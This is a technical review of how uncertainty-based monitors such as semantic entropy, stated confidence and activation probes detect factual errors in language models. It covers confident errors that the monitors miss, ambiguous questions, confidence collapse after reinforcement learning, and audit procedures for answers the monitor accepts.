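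Some of the low-uncertainty answers marked wrong may be right. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* prints six examples, one per model, and at least two are doubtful. Asked for the measure of the number of different species in an area, Gemma gave the standard term, "species richness", but the reference answer was "biodiversity". Asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, Gemma's tuned version named Molly Parker, who played her in the remake, while the reference named June Lockhart, from the original series. The researchers had already removed between 10% and 45% of the apparent errors using rules for synonyms, near-matches and similar cases. Answers marked wrong need especially careful checking when the model is confident, since it may be confident because it is right.

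### Errors that survive rephrasing

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) sorted errors using a more lenient test of knowledge. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly and asked them again, varying the wording, instructions and sampling settings without adding information. If any version produced the correct answer, they classed the error as recoverable. If none did, they classed it as persistent when the model never expressed doubt, and as expressed uncertainty when the model did so at least once.

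Kim and colleagues call the first two categories "semantic illusion" and "confabulation". The first term comes from psychology, where people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. The term "confabulation" can mislead readers of the *Nature* study, which uses it for arbitrary errors that change from one sample to the next. Kim and colleagues use it for errors that no rewording corrects, which semantic entropy can easily miss.

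The study tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions. Each question had a pool of 30 paraphrases, but about ten were enough for fairly stable labels. These labels agreed with those from the full pool at a kappa of about 0.8 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). More paraphrases can only change an error's label from persistent to recoverable, so the measured share of persistent errors is an upper limit.

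Testing ten paraphrases will still miss some cases where the model knows the answer. For the median recoverable error, Llama answered only 13% of the paraphrases correctly. If each paraphrase had an independent 13% chance of success, all ten would fail 25% of the time (0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.25). The opposite mistake is also possible, because one correct answer in dozens of attempts may be a lucky guess. Simhi and colleagues required six correct answers out of six before counting a model as knowing the answer, whereas here one is enough, so the two studies' estimates of how often models err despite knowing the answer aren't comparable.

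Kim and colleagues labelled the errors twice, once when they instructed the model only to answer and once when they also invited it to say "I don't know". They then ran seven uncertainty-based detectors, some of which use internal activations, on the original questions. The table shows each category's share of all errors and the average percentage that the detectors missed, with the standard deviation across detectors.

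| Category | Share, answer-only instructions | Missed | Share, with "I don't know" allowed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.36 | 34.2 ± 25.6% | 0.04 | 50.4 ± 33.5% |
| Recoverable | 0.62 | 35.6 ± 24.7% | 0.64 | 35.9 ± 24.9% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 0.02 | 22.9 ± 21.4% | 0.32 | 30.8 ± 23.0% |

Once the models could say "I don't know", they expressed uncertainty in place of most of their persistent errors. The few that remained were errors the models asserted under every instruction, and the detectors missed half of them. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern. When a prompt told models to decline questions beyond their knowledge, they gave up ordinary errors more readily than high-confidence ones. The high-confidence errors were also more likely to remain after the models were trained to refuse.

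The 50.4% miss rate applies to 4% of the errors, so these misses make up about 2% of all errors, while missed recoverable errors make up about 23%. Weighted by category size, the overall miss rate is about 35% under either labelling. The detectors saw the same questions both times, and the new instruction mainly regrouped the errors. An operator whose prompt doesn't invite "I don't know" will still receive many of the regrouped errors as confident answers.

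The detectors' miss rates also varied widely, with one standard deviation either side of the 50.4% average running from 17% to 84%. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular detector, and the rise from 34.2% may not hold for most of them. The study also doesn't report false-alarm rates on correct answers alongside these miss rates, so we can't tell how well the detectors distinguished wrong answers from correct ones.

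Under the answer-only instructions, the detectors gave their highest average score, 0.61, to the expressed-uncertainty category, compared with 0.54 for persistent errors and 0.43 for recoverable ones. A test set with many answers that express doubt will therefore make a detector look better at finding confident errors than it is.

### Where low-uncertainty errors come from

A model can learn an error from its training text. If 95% of the passages that quote a famous line misquote it, a well-calibrated predictor gives the misquotation a probability of about 95%. This is why semantic entropy does poorly on TruthfulQA's common misconceptions, with an AUROC of only 0.58. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes an agent that looks up a fact only when its entropy is high. Entropy separated most of the model's errors from its correct answers, but popular misquotations had low entropy, so the agent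 skipped the search that could have corrected them.

Models can also learn a false answer that no text states. If nearly everyone with a certain surname in the training data comes from one country, the model may confidently assign that country to someone with that surname, even if it has learned nothing else about them. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) studied errors from such spurious correlations in controlled experiments. The errors often came with high confidence, escaped both confidence-based detectors and probes, and persisted in larger models and after refusal training. Because the experimenters controlled the correlations, the results are stronger evidence about what causes these errors than sorting errors after the fact.

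Widespread misconceptions probably don't explain most self-consistent errors. Models trained on much of the same web text should learn the same misconceptions, but Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The larger Llama model may have known more of the answers, which would lower the overlap. The researchers don't determine what causes these errors, but suggest controlled experiments to find out.

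Reasoning mistakes can be just as consistent, as in the division example, where the model read "a third" as the number 3. Changing the numbers can expose such a mistake. If the model also read "a quarter" as 4, it would answer 8 to "What is a quarter divided by a half?", where the correct answer is a half. Paraphrasing might not expose the mistake if every version kept the phrase "a third".

Other errors depend on the prompt, as the Greenland example did. *HACK* compared the errors that different kinds of prompt produced on questions the same model could otherwise answer correctly, and found Jaccard indices of 0.29 to 0.47. At those values, two prompts that each caused 100 errors would have 45 to 64 in common. Rewriting a system prompt can therefore remove many confident errors and introduce others.

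These causes can combine, and no single test separates them. A learned association may affect the answer only under certain prompts. In Kim and colleagues' scheme, a misconception and a reasoning mistake can both count as persistent, although searching for the facts might correct only the misconception. They suggest that persistent errors come from missing or inaccessible knowledge, but the labels alone aren't enough to confirm this hypothesis.

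### Auditing the answers that the monitor accepts

Operators usually review the answers a monitor flags, so they may never see the errors it misses. An audit therefore has to sample the accepted answers too. The following procedure combines the tests above.

1. Draw two random samples from recent traffic, one from the answers with the lowest uncertainty scores and one from all the others. Set refusals aside first. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that practised refusals have low entropy, like confident correct answers, so they would make the low-uncertainty group look safer than it is. Sample important topics separately, especially citations, where the same paper found that the relation between entropy and error reverses.

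2. Have people check each answer against outside sources without seeing its score. Where they call a low-uncertainty answer wrong, a second person should check the reference as well as the answer. This matters most when errors are rare. If 4% of the answers are wrong and the checkers reject 5% of the correct ones by mistake, the apparent error rate is 8.8%, and more than half of the "errors" are false.

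3. Estimate how many errors the low-uncertainty group contains. Suppose that 7,000 of 10,000 answers are in this group, and 12 of a sample of 300 are wrong. The estimated error rate is 4%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 7%, which implies about 280 errors. If 40% of the other 3,000 answers are wrong, they contain 1,200 errors, and the low-uncertainty group accounts for about 19% of the total. If a sample of 300 contains no errors at all, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

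4. Check whether the error rate keeps falling as the score falls. With 20% of answers wrong, an ordinary monitor with an AUROC of 0.815 would have an error rate of 3.1% one standard deviation below the average correct answer and 0.9% two standard deviations below it. With 30% of errors hidden, both rates would be about 7%. A floor like this is better evidence of hidden errors than a z-ROC slope, although finding one takes a large sample. If many answers tie at a semantic entropy of 0, the operator can use token entropy to divide them further.

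5. Put each confirmed error to the model again, using about ten paraphrases with greedy decoding. Then repeat the original question with the system prompt removed, and with permission to say "I don't know". Several correct answers suggest that the prompt caused the error, while a single one could be luck. For calculations, change the numbers and see whether the same faulty rule predicts the new answers. If the error survives all of this, look for the false claim, or a misleading association, in text the model is likely to have learned from.

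6. Keep the confirmed errors as a test set, and draw new random samples for the next estimate of the error rate. Fixing the known cases would make a reused sample look better without showing whether other errors remain. Repeat the audit whenever the model or the system prompt changes, since either change can replace many of the old confident errors with new ones.

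## Testing the score on ambiguous questions and after further training

An AUROC measures how well a score works for one model on one set of questions. A score that separates errors from correct answers well on trivia can do badly on questions with several right answers, and training the model further can change how well the score works even if the monitor stays the same.

### When several answers are right

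Suppose a user asks for the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*. Elsa and Anna are both correct. A model that knows the film and names each princess in five of ten samples has a semantic entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Another model wrongly answers "Moana" in all ten samples and has a semantic entropy of 0. A monitor that flags entropy above 0.5 nats flags the first model and passes the second.

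Researchers call uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic, and uncertainty that comes from the question aleatoric. The two need different responses. If the model lacks a fact, the system can look it up. If several answers would do, the system can pass on the one the model gave, and if the user has left out a necessary detail, it should ask for it. The spread of the model's answers looks similar in all three cases.

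Questions with several right answers can make a monitor much less accurate. In the running example, the monitor flags 120 of 200 wrong answers and 80 of 800 correct ones. Suppose users also ask 200 such questions. The model answers them all correctly, but its scores on them are distributed like those of its wrong answers. The monitor then flags 120 of these too. Its false-alarm rate doubles to 20%, its AUROC falls from 0.86 to 0.79, and only 37.5% of its flags are on wrong answers, down from 60%.

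### Comparing scores with known answer distributions

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain why entropy works on ordinary test questions and why the explanation fails on ambiguous ones. They compare the model's distribution over meanings, p, with a true distribution p*, and split the model's expected log loss into two parts:

loss = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The entropy H(p*) is the aleatoric part, which no model can remove. The KL divergence is the epistemic part, the extra loss from having the wrong distribution. If only one answer is right, H(p*) is 0 and the epistemic part is −log p(right answer).

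In that case, entropy limits error in two ways. High entropy limits how much probability any answer can have. With two candidate answers and an entropy of at least 0.5 nats, neither can have more than 80%, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least −ln 0.8, or 0.22. Low entropy gives only a statistical guarantee. An entropy below about 0.2 nats means that one answer has at least 95% of the probability. If that answer is wrong, the right one has at most 5%, so the loss is at least 3.0 nats. A model with an average loss of 0.3 nats can therefore be this confidently wrong on at most 10% of questions, though for an accurate model that could be most of its errors.

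Neither bound holds when several answers are right. If a model splits its probability evenly between two answers, the KL divergence is 0 when the true distribution is also even and 0.69 when only one answer is right. The model's distribution is the same either way, so no score computed from it alone can distinguish the two cases. The proof doesn't cover P(True) or probes, which use other information.

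To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer distributions. They estimated these from how often each answer appears with the question's key terms in English Wikipedia. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", they counted 31 matches for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, or 35%, 36% and 29%. They did this for 468 questions from a set called MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA. They then calculated how often a score correctly picks, from two questions, the one with the larger KL divergence. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance. These are the results for semantic entropy in base models:

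| Model | TriviaQA (one right answer) | AmbigQA | MAQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Other kinds of score also did worse on MAQA than on TriviaQA. Disagreement among the three models fell from 0.85 to 0.51, and small neural-network probes fell from about 0.7 to about 0.6. As Gemma grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, semantic entropy improved from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA, so an operator who tested only on trivia would think the larger model was easier to monitor.

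The test measures whether entropy reveals that a model has the wrong mix of answers, so these near-random figures don't mean that a monitor would do no better than chance at finding wrong answers. For example, a model that answers "heat" every time is always right about the fire triangle, and its entropy is 0. But it never mentions fuel or oxygen, so its KL divergence is about 1.9 nats, and the test counts the low entropy as a mistake. The test also relies on the assumption that the ideal mix follows Wikipedia's word counts. Two other text collections gave similar results, but nobody has shown that a perfectly informed model would say "oxygen" 29% of the time.

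### Finding wrong answers among ambiguous questions

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to a monitor's job, because they marked each answer right or wrong. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one accepts any of several, and one lacks a detail the model needs, as in "Which Indo-Aryan language, mainly spoken in that region, is officially recognized in India?"

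They report the prediction–rejection ratio (PRR), which sums up the risk–coverage curve in one number. It is 0 if withholding the most uncertain answers works no better than withholding answers at random and 1 if the score ranks every wrong answer above every right one. Each cell gives the PRR for questions with one right answer, then for questions with several:

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 14B |
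|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.61, 0.64 | 0.61, 0.48 | 0.53, 0.53 |
| Token entropy | 0.57, 0.54 | 0.59, 0.50 | 0.57, 0.57 |
| Stated confidence | 0.43, 0.20 | 0.44, 0.34 | 0.57, 0.40 |

Semantic entropy got clearly worse for only one of the three models. All three are instruction-tuned, and Tomov and colleagues found that such models usually repeat a single answer even when several are right. This habit probably protects the monitor from false alarms, since a tuned model that always says "heat" doesn't trigger one, but it makes the score do worse in a test based on KL divergence. Of the scores, stated confidence got worse most consistently.

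The questions with a missing detail caused more trouble. The models asked for clarification on at most 3.5% of them, and Gemma never did. The prompt probably contributed, because it required a one-sentence answer with no extra text. When Goloburda and colleagues mixed these questions with the single-answer ones and counted any definite answer to them as wrong, the PRR of semantic entropy was 0.53 for Llama, 0.43 for Gemma and 0.39 for Qwen. The models had often kept to one interpretation. For Qwen, stated confidence had the highest PRR of all the scores, at 0.56, so a score that is poor on one kind of ambiguity can be useful on another.

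A monitor might do better if it knew which questions were ambiguous. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, found that errors rise steeply with semantic entropy on clear questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones. They trained one small network to predict errors on clear questions and another for ambiguous ones, then chose between them using either ambiguity labels or a predicted probability of ambiguity. These are the PRRs for Qwen3-14B:

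| Score and question set | No ambiguity information | Labels | Predicted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| Six scores combined, AmbigQA | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| Six scores combined, TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |

Oddly, predicted ambiguity helped more than the ambiguity labels themselves, even though the predictor was far from accurate, with an AUROC of about 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. The prediction may also carry information about errors that is unrelated to ambiguity, since the predictor uses uncertainty scores as inputs. One score that was weak by itself on TriviaQA rose from 0.204 to 0.568 with the predicted ambiguity but didn't improve with the labels.

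The TriviaQA labels are doubtful too. They came from another language model, and the paper puts the ambiguous share of TriviaQA at about 16%, but its accuracy figures imply that the labels marked nearly half the questions as ambiguous. Results on AmbigQA, which people labeled, suggest a modest benefit that shrinks when the monitor already combines several scores.

Detecting ambiguity directly is also hard. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) had a model list the ways a question could be read, grouped the readings by meaning, and calculated the entropy over the groups. For "When did the series The Office end?", the readings would include the American and British versions. Unlike comparing answers, this can detect ambiguity even when the model gives the same guess for every reading. The method's average AUROC for detecting ambiguity on three benchmarks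 was 0.633, against 0.609 for methods that compare answers, and it used at most a quarter as many output tokens. But if the scores for ambiguous and clear questions followed bell curves of equal spread, a system with an AUROC of 0.633 that caught 80% of the ambiguous questions would also ask for clarification on 64% of the clear ones.

### Differences between subjects

In *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers*, Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025) measured how well token entropy predicts errors on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, mostly with ten options each. For the model Phi-4, entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73 in biology and 0.55 in mathematics. They conclude that entropy predicts errors better on questions that test knowledge than on questions that require reasoning.

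The rest of their results support this only weakly. Phi-4's AUROC was lowest for law, at 0.50, below its figure for mathematics. In a more direct test, they had a large Mistral model label each question by whether it needed complex reasoning. Phi-4's AUROC was 0.59 on questions that didn't need it and 0.56 on those that did, and the largest gap among the four models was 0.07. The choice of model affected AUROC much more. Over all subjects, Phi-4 had an AUROC of 0.58 and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model had 0.77. Qwen's figure for mathematics equalled Phi-4's for biology.

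The models also gave their answers in one or two tokens, so these figures are weak evidence about a model that reasons at length before answering. An operator can't predict how well a monitor will work from whether a subject is labeled "knowledge" or "reasoning", and has to test the monitor on each subject.

### When the question lacks information

Missing information is a harder case, because the model may know the subject well and still have no basis for an answer. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 500 medical exam questions. They replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted that choice as correct.

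| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average stated confidence | Wrong with confidence above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 0.86 | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 0.87 | 42.4% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 0.69 | 18.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 1.00 | 76.0% |

GPT-5 chose the safe option only half as often as GPT-4o, but it would be easier to monitor. A rule that flagged answers with a stated confidence of 0.8 or less would catch about 77% of GPT-5's errors, 31% of GPT-4o's and almost none of Mistral's. The rule might also flag many of GPT-5's correct answers, since the model's average confidence on the unaltered questions was only 0.81, and the study doesn't report how confidence varied across those answers.

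The fifth model, Llama-3-8B, had an average stated confidence of 0.97, which did not reflect the uncertainty in its token probabilities. The option it chose had an average probability of 0.28, little more than the 0.25 of an even split among four options.

The low abstention rates partly reflect the design. The questions kept all their clinical details but lacked the correct option, so a model that knew the answer could abstain only by wrongly calling the information insufficient. In a second experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues left the questions intact and added warnings that details might be missing. They criticise the models for staying confident, but accuracy hardly changed, so there was no reason for confidence to fall.

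In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On a sample of 50 replies, four AI judges accepted between 66% and 84% as suitably cautious, while the stricter of two independent clinicians accepted 52%. The AI judges also tended to favour models from their own developer. An evaluator who relied on AI judges to label errors would therefore miss many of the overconfident replies that the monitor should catch.

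The deletions also need checking. Afrasyab audited 33 of the shortened prompts and found that 14 could still be answered. An operator who builds such a test should have an expert confirm that each shortened question lacks information needed to answer it, then compare the scores on the full and shortened versions. A useful score should be higher on the shortened version.

### What reinforcement learning does to confidence

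Developers now train most leading models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The reward is typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, which favors models that show less uncertainty. Suppose that on some kind of problem the model's first choice is right 60% of the time and its second choice 40%. A model that samples them in those proportions is calibrated, and its average reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it always gives its first choice, its average reward rises to 0.60. Its semantic entropy drops from 0.67 nats to 0, but its first choice is still wrong 40% of the time.

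Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) recorded this shift in Qwen3-8B in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They trained the model on mathematics with GRPO, which reinforces the better of several answers to the same problem. On problems from AIME 2024, a competition for school students, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. They also offer a proof that the best possible policy puts all its probability on one response. This overstates the pressure towards a single response, because a model that alternated between two correct responses would also earn the full reward, although the reward does nothing to preserve such variety.

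Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether the loss of entropy is connected to the overconfidence. After they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, both its correct and its incorrect responses had higher probabilities, and the gap between the two had narrowed. They then added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised entropy. Penalising entropy made the overconfidence worse, while rewarding it reduced the overconfidence, more so with the larger of two rewards. Because the researchers changed entropy deliberately, this is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation would be.

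None of this shows whether the monitor still works. The same is true of OpenAI's 2023 calibration plots for GPT-4, which showed that post-training made the model less calibrated, and of the overconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found in many instruction-tuned models. A monitor can still work on an overconfident model, provided the model is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right.

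### Whether a new threshold would repair the monitor

Training can narrow the gap in average confidence between correct and wrong answers without lowering sensitivity, because d′ measures the gap in standard deviations. Suppose that before training, a model's correct answers have an average confidence of 0.90 and its wrong answers 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each group. After training, the averages are 0.96 and 0.94, with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each group. The gap shrinks from 0.05 to 0.02, but d′ is 1 both times.

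A monitor that flags answers with confidence below 0.84 catches 42% of errors before training, with a false-alarm rate of 12%. After training, it catches practically none. Moving the threshold to 0.936 restores both rates exactly. In the experiment on Qwen3-8B, variance fell from 0.006 to 0.001, so the standard deviation shrank by a factor of about 2.4. If the gap between correct and incorrect answers had shrunk by the same factor, the monitor could still have worked as well as before with an adjusted threshold.

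The damage is permanent if training erases the order of the scores. If a model once gave 60% of its samples to one answer on a hard question and 90% on an easier one, and now gives 100% on both, no threshold can tell the two apart. AUROC shows which of these has happened. Ma and colleagues report it before and after training for five sets of mathematics problems. The last two columns convert the averages into hit rates at a false-alarm rate of 10%, assuming bell curves of equal spread:

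| Score | AUROC before | AUROC after | Errors caught before | Errors caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.776 | 0.749 | 42% | 37% |
| Stated confidence | 0.609 | 0.532 | 19% | 12% |

The paper reports 0.796 as the first average, but its figures for the five sets average 0.776, so the drop for token probability is 0.027, not 0.047. The drop is uneven, with a rise on one of the five sets. AIME has only 30 problems a year, and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so a change of this size could be due to chance. On three sets of programming problems, AUROC rose after the same kind of training, in one case from 0.659 to 0.788.

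An operator who used token probabilities could therefore fix most of the problem by choosing a new threshold. The old threshold would fail badly because nearly every answer now has high confidence. Stated confidence was a poor score before the further training and barely better than chance afterwards, so no threshold would make it useful.

*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a clearer case. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a model gave only four different confidence values on a set of mathematics problems. Using any of the four as the cutoff for accepting answers left between 33.8% and 35.7% of the accepted answers wrong. An operator who could tolerate an error rate of at most 30% would have had no usable cutoff.

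Instruction tuning has had mixed effects. In the experiments by Tomov and colleagues, semantic entropy did worse on TriviaQA in the tuned model than in the base model for Gemma (0.76 against 0.91) and Qwen (0.73 against 0.87), but slightly better for Llama (0.84 against 0.80). Cacioli's corrected AUROCs for Llama-3 barely differed between the two versions. Neural-network probes did better on the tuned version of all three of Tomov and colleagues' models. For Qwen, their figure rose from 0.69 to 0.80, so the activations still contained information that the spread of answers no longer showed. Where tuning has only sharpened the distribution, a fitted sampling temperature like the one Lamb and colleagues used may restore some of the spread.

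### Training that keeps confidence informative

Developers can change the reward so that it also pays for accurate confidence. A method called RLCR, from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), has the model state a confidence q along with its answer and subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected reward is highest, at p², when its stated confidence q equals p. The model therefore gains both from being right more often and from reporting its chances accurately. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, without the penalty, stated a confidence of 85% to 100% on every question in every test set. It looked well calibrated on one of them, CommonsenseQA, because the questions were easy enough to justify that confidence.

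*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that accuracy and calibration improved together. In the comparison on Qwen3-8B, RLCR raised the AUROC of stated confidence on the five mathematics sets to 0.753, compared with 0.532 for GRPO. Its average accuracy was 56.5%, slightly below GRPO's 57.4%, but the gap was much larger on AIME 2024, where RLCR scored 32.8% and GRPO 40.0%. Ma and colleagues argue that the two goals conflict. When a model is overconfident, making its correct answers more likely also tends to raise its confidence, while the calibration penalty pushes confidence down.

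The paper's own method, DCPO, applies the correctness reward to the reasoning and the calibration reward to the tokens that state the confidence. The target for that confidence combines whether the individual answer is correct with the share of correct answers in the whole group of attempts, which is a steadier measure of how hard the problem is. Accuracy stayed level with GRPO's at about 60%, and the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.86 on MATH-500, 0.91 on AIME 2024 and 0.95 on AIME 2025.

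Developers can also keep entropy from collapsing without changing the reward. Jin and colleagues increased the entropy bonus whenever the model's entropy fell below its level before training, and reduced it otherwise. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was higher than without the bonus, so the model didn't need to lose variety to improve.

A higher AUROC after such training may only mean that the model has learned which questions are hard, which is the usual problem with mixed test sets. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B to report its confidence early in a task. For three versions of the training, AUROC across all tasks rose by 0.05 to 0.10, but it fell by 0.04 to 0.25 when the researchers compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. Only the largest fall was statistically distinguishable from zero, and it was based on seven tasks.

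*RL-ARC* (2026) also checked its calibration training by randomly shuffling the trained model's confidence scores among its answers. This kept the overall distribution of confidence the same but removed any link between scores and particular answers. Calibration got worse, so the improvement from training had not come only from a better overall distribution. However, the test is easy to pass, since any score that contains some information about error should pass it.

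### When to test again

It is safest to test before a new version goes live, while the old one is still available for comparison. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compares confidence across three stages of training, and a developer who tests after each stage can see which one caused a problem. The intervals below are suggestions, but a busy or high-risk system may need shorter ones.

| When | What to test | What to do with the result |
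|---|---|---|
| The model changes or gets further training | Run both versions on the same labelled questions. Compare AUROC for each score, then the hit and false-alarm rates at the old threshold. | If AUROC holds, fit a new threshold. If it falls, try another score first. |
| The prompt or sampling temperature changes | Repeat the same test. | As above. |
| Users start asking a new kind of question | Label a sample and compute AUROC for that kind alone. | Set a separate threshold, or send those questions to a person if the score doesn't work on them. |
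| Every week | Compare the share of answers flagged with the usual share. This needs no labels. | Run the full test if the share shifts sharply. A service may have changed its model without notice. |
| Every three months | Label a fresh sample of real traffic, recording every acceptable answer and any missing details. | Report false alarms separately for questions with several right answers, and misses separately for questions that lack information. |

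Small test sets will miss moderate drops in AUROC. If 20% of answers are wrong and AUROC is near 0.78, a test with 1,000 answers from each version can't reliably distinguish a drop of 0.03 from chance. Narrowing the 95% confidence interval for the difference to ±0.03 takes nearly 4,000 answers from each version, and more if the new version makes fewer errors. A larger drop, like the one from 0.61 to 0.53 for Qwen3-8B's stated confidence, would usually show up with 1,000 answers from each.

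## Adding evidence beyond output uncertainty

To catch errors that a model makes with no more output uncertainty than its correct answers, an operator needs information from elsewhere, such as the model's activations, a second model or an outside source. Changing the threshold or testing further will not catch them. Each added source of information requires extra resources and raises its own false alarms, so the operator should first check that it finds errors the monitor now misses.

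### Testing a signal on the accepted answers

In the running example, the monitor accepts 80 of the 200 wrong answers and 720 of the 800 correct ones. A second signal helps catch the missed errors only if it can distinguish those 80 wrong answers from the 720 correct ones, which AUROC over all 1,000 answers doesn't measure.

Suppose a second signal perfectly separates errors from correct answers among the 200 flagged answers but is random on the accepted ones. If we treat the monitor's output as simply "flagged" or "not flagged", its AUROC is 0.75. The operator uses the second signal to clear the 80 false alarms and ranks them as the safest answers. The 120 flagged errors then rank above all 800 correct answers. The 80 missed errors rank above the 80 cleared answers and, on average, above half of the other 720 correct answers. Errors therefore rank higher in 131,200 of the 160,000 pairs of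 an error and a correct answer, so AUROC rises to 0.82, although the operator has avoided 80 unnecessary reviews and found no additional errors.

Suppose an added signal flags 40 of the 80 missed errors and 36 of the 720 accepted correct answers. Together with the monitor, it catches 160 errors and raises 116 false alarms. Catching 160 errors by lowering the original threshold would mean flagging about 195 correct answers. An added signal is worth using only if it raises fewer false alarms than a lower threshold that catches as many errors, because lowering the threshold needs no additional measurement.

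A signal can also look useful when it only repeats the information in the uncertainty score. Accepted answers just under the threshold are more likely to be wrong than those far below it, so in the bell-curve example the uncertainty score still has an AUROC of 0.77 among the accepted answers. A second signal that merely copied the score would also get 0.77. A stricter test compares wrong and correct answers that have about the same uncertainty score, such as all those with a semantic entropy of 0. The audit of accepted answers supplies the labels. With 1,000 accepted answers, 100 of them wrong, an AUROC near 0.70 has a 95% interval of about ±0.06.

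Most results below are AUROCs over all answers, so they show which signals are promising but not whether those signals would pass this test.

### Probes

A probe computes its score from activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model produces as it processes text. The usual kind is a logistic regression:

P(correct) = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation vector at one layer, often at the last token of the answer. Training fits the weights w and the constant b to answers already marked right or wrong. The trained probe needs no repeated sampling and very little computation, but the operator needs access to the activations, which usually means running an open model.

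Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained probes on TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions about common misconceptions come with both correct and incorrect answers. They fed each answer to the model, recorded the activations at its last token, and tested each probe only on questions outside its training data. These are the AUROCs for four of their models:

| Model | Token entropy | P(True) | Semantic entropy | Probe |
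|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

Across all 11 models, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97. A simpler rule worked about as well. It checks whether a new answer's activations are closer to the average for correct answers or the average for wrong ones. On GPT-2, this rule reached 0.69 with 25 labelled examples and 0.76 with 100. Features of the activations that used no labels reached only 0.51 to 0.62.

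The labels used to train a probe also determine what it detects. Cho and colleagues point out that a probe trained to predict semantic entropy still measures uncertainty, only with less compute, so it will miss the same errors that the model makes consistently.

Part of the gap in the table comes from the design of the test, in which the models read answers supplied by TruthfulQA instead of writing their own. Semantic entropy in its standard form depends only on the question, so it would give a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question the same score. If every question had one of each, its AUROC would be 0.5, however well it worked in use. The probe may also have had an easier task than in deployment, because Cacioli's force-decoding experiments showed that supplied wrong answers can be much easier to detect than the model's own. Cho and colleagues leave free-form answers to future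 work. In the *Nature* study, where the models wrote their own answers, a classifier trained on activations did clearly worse than semantic entropy.

The advantage disappeared on ordinary questions. For Qwen2-7B, P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95 on three other question sets, and the simple averaging rule 0.91 to 0.97. Probes therefore look most useful for misconceptions, which models often state with confidence. But Cho and colleagues didn't separate confident errors from uncertain ones, so an operator still has to run the test on accepted answers.

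### Whether a probe works on new topics and models

A probe trained on one question set often fails on another. Cho and colleagues tested their TruthfulQA probes on three other sets, covering science, common sense and fact-checking. They also trained probes on several sets together and tested them on a set left out of training.

| Model | Tested on TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA probe on the other sets | Probe trained on several sets |
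|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

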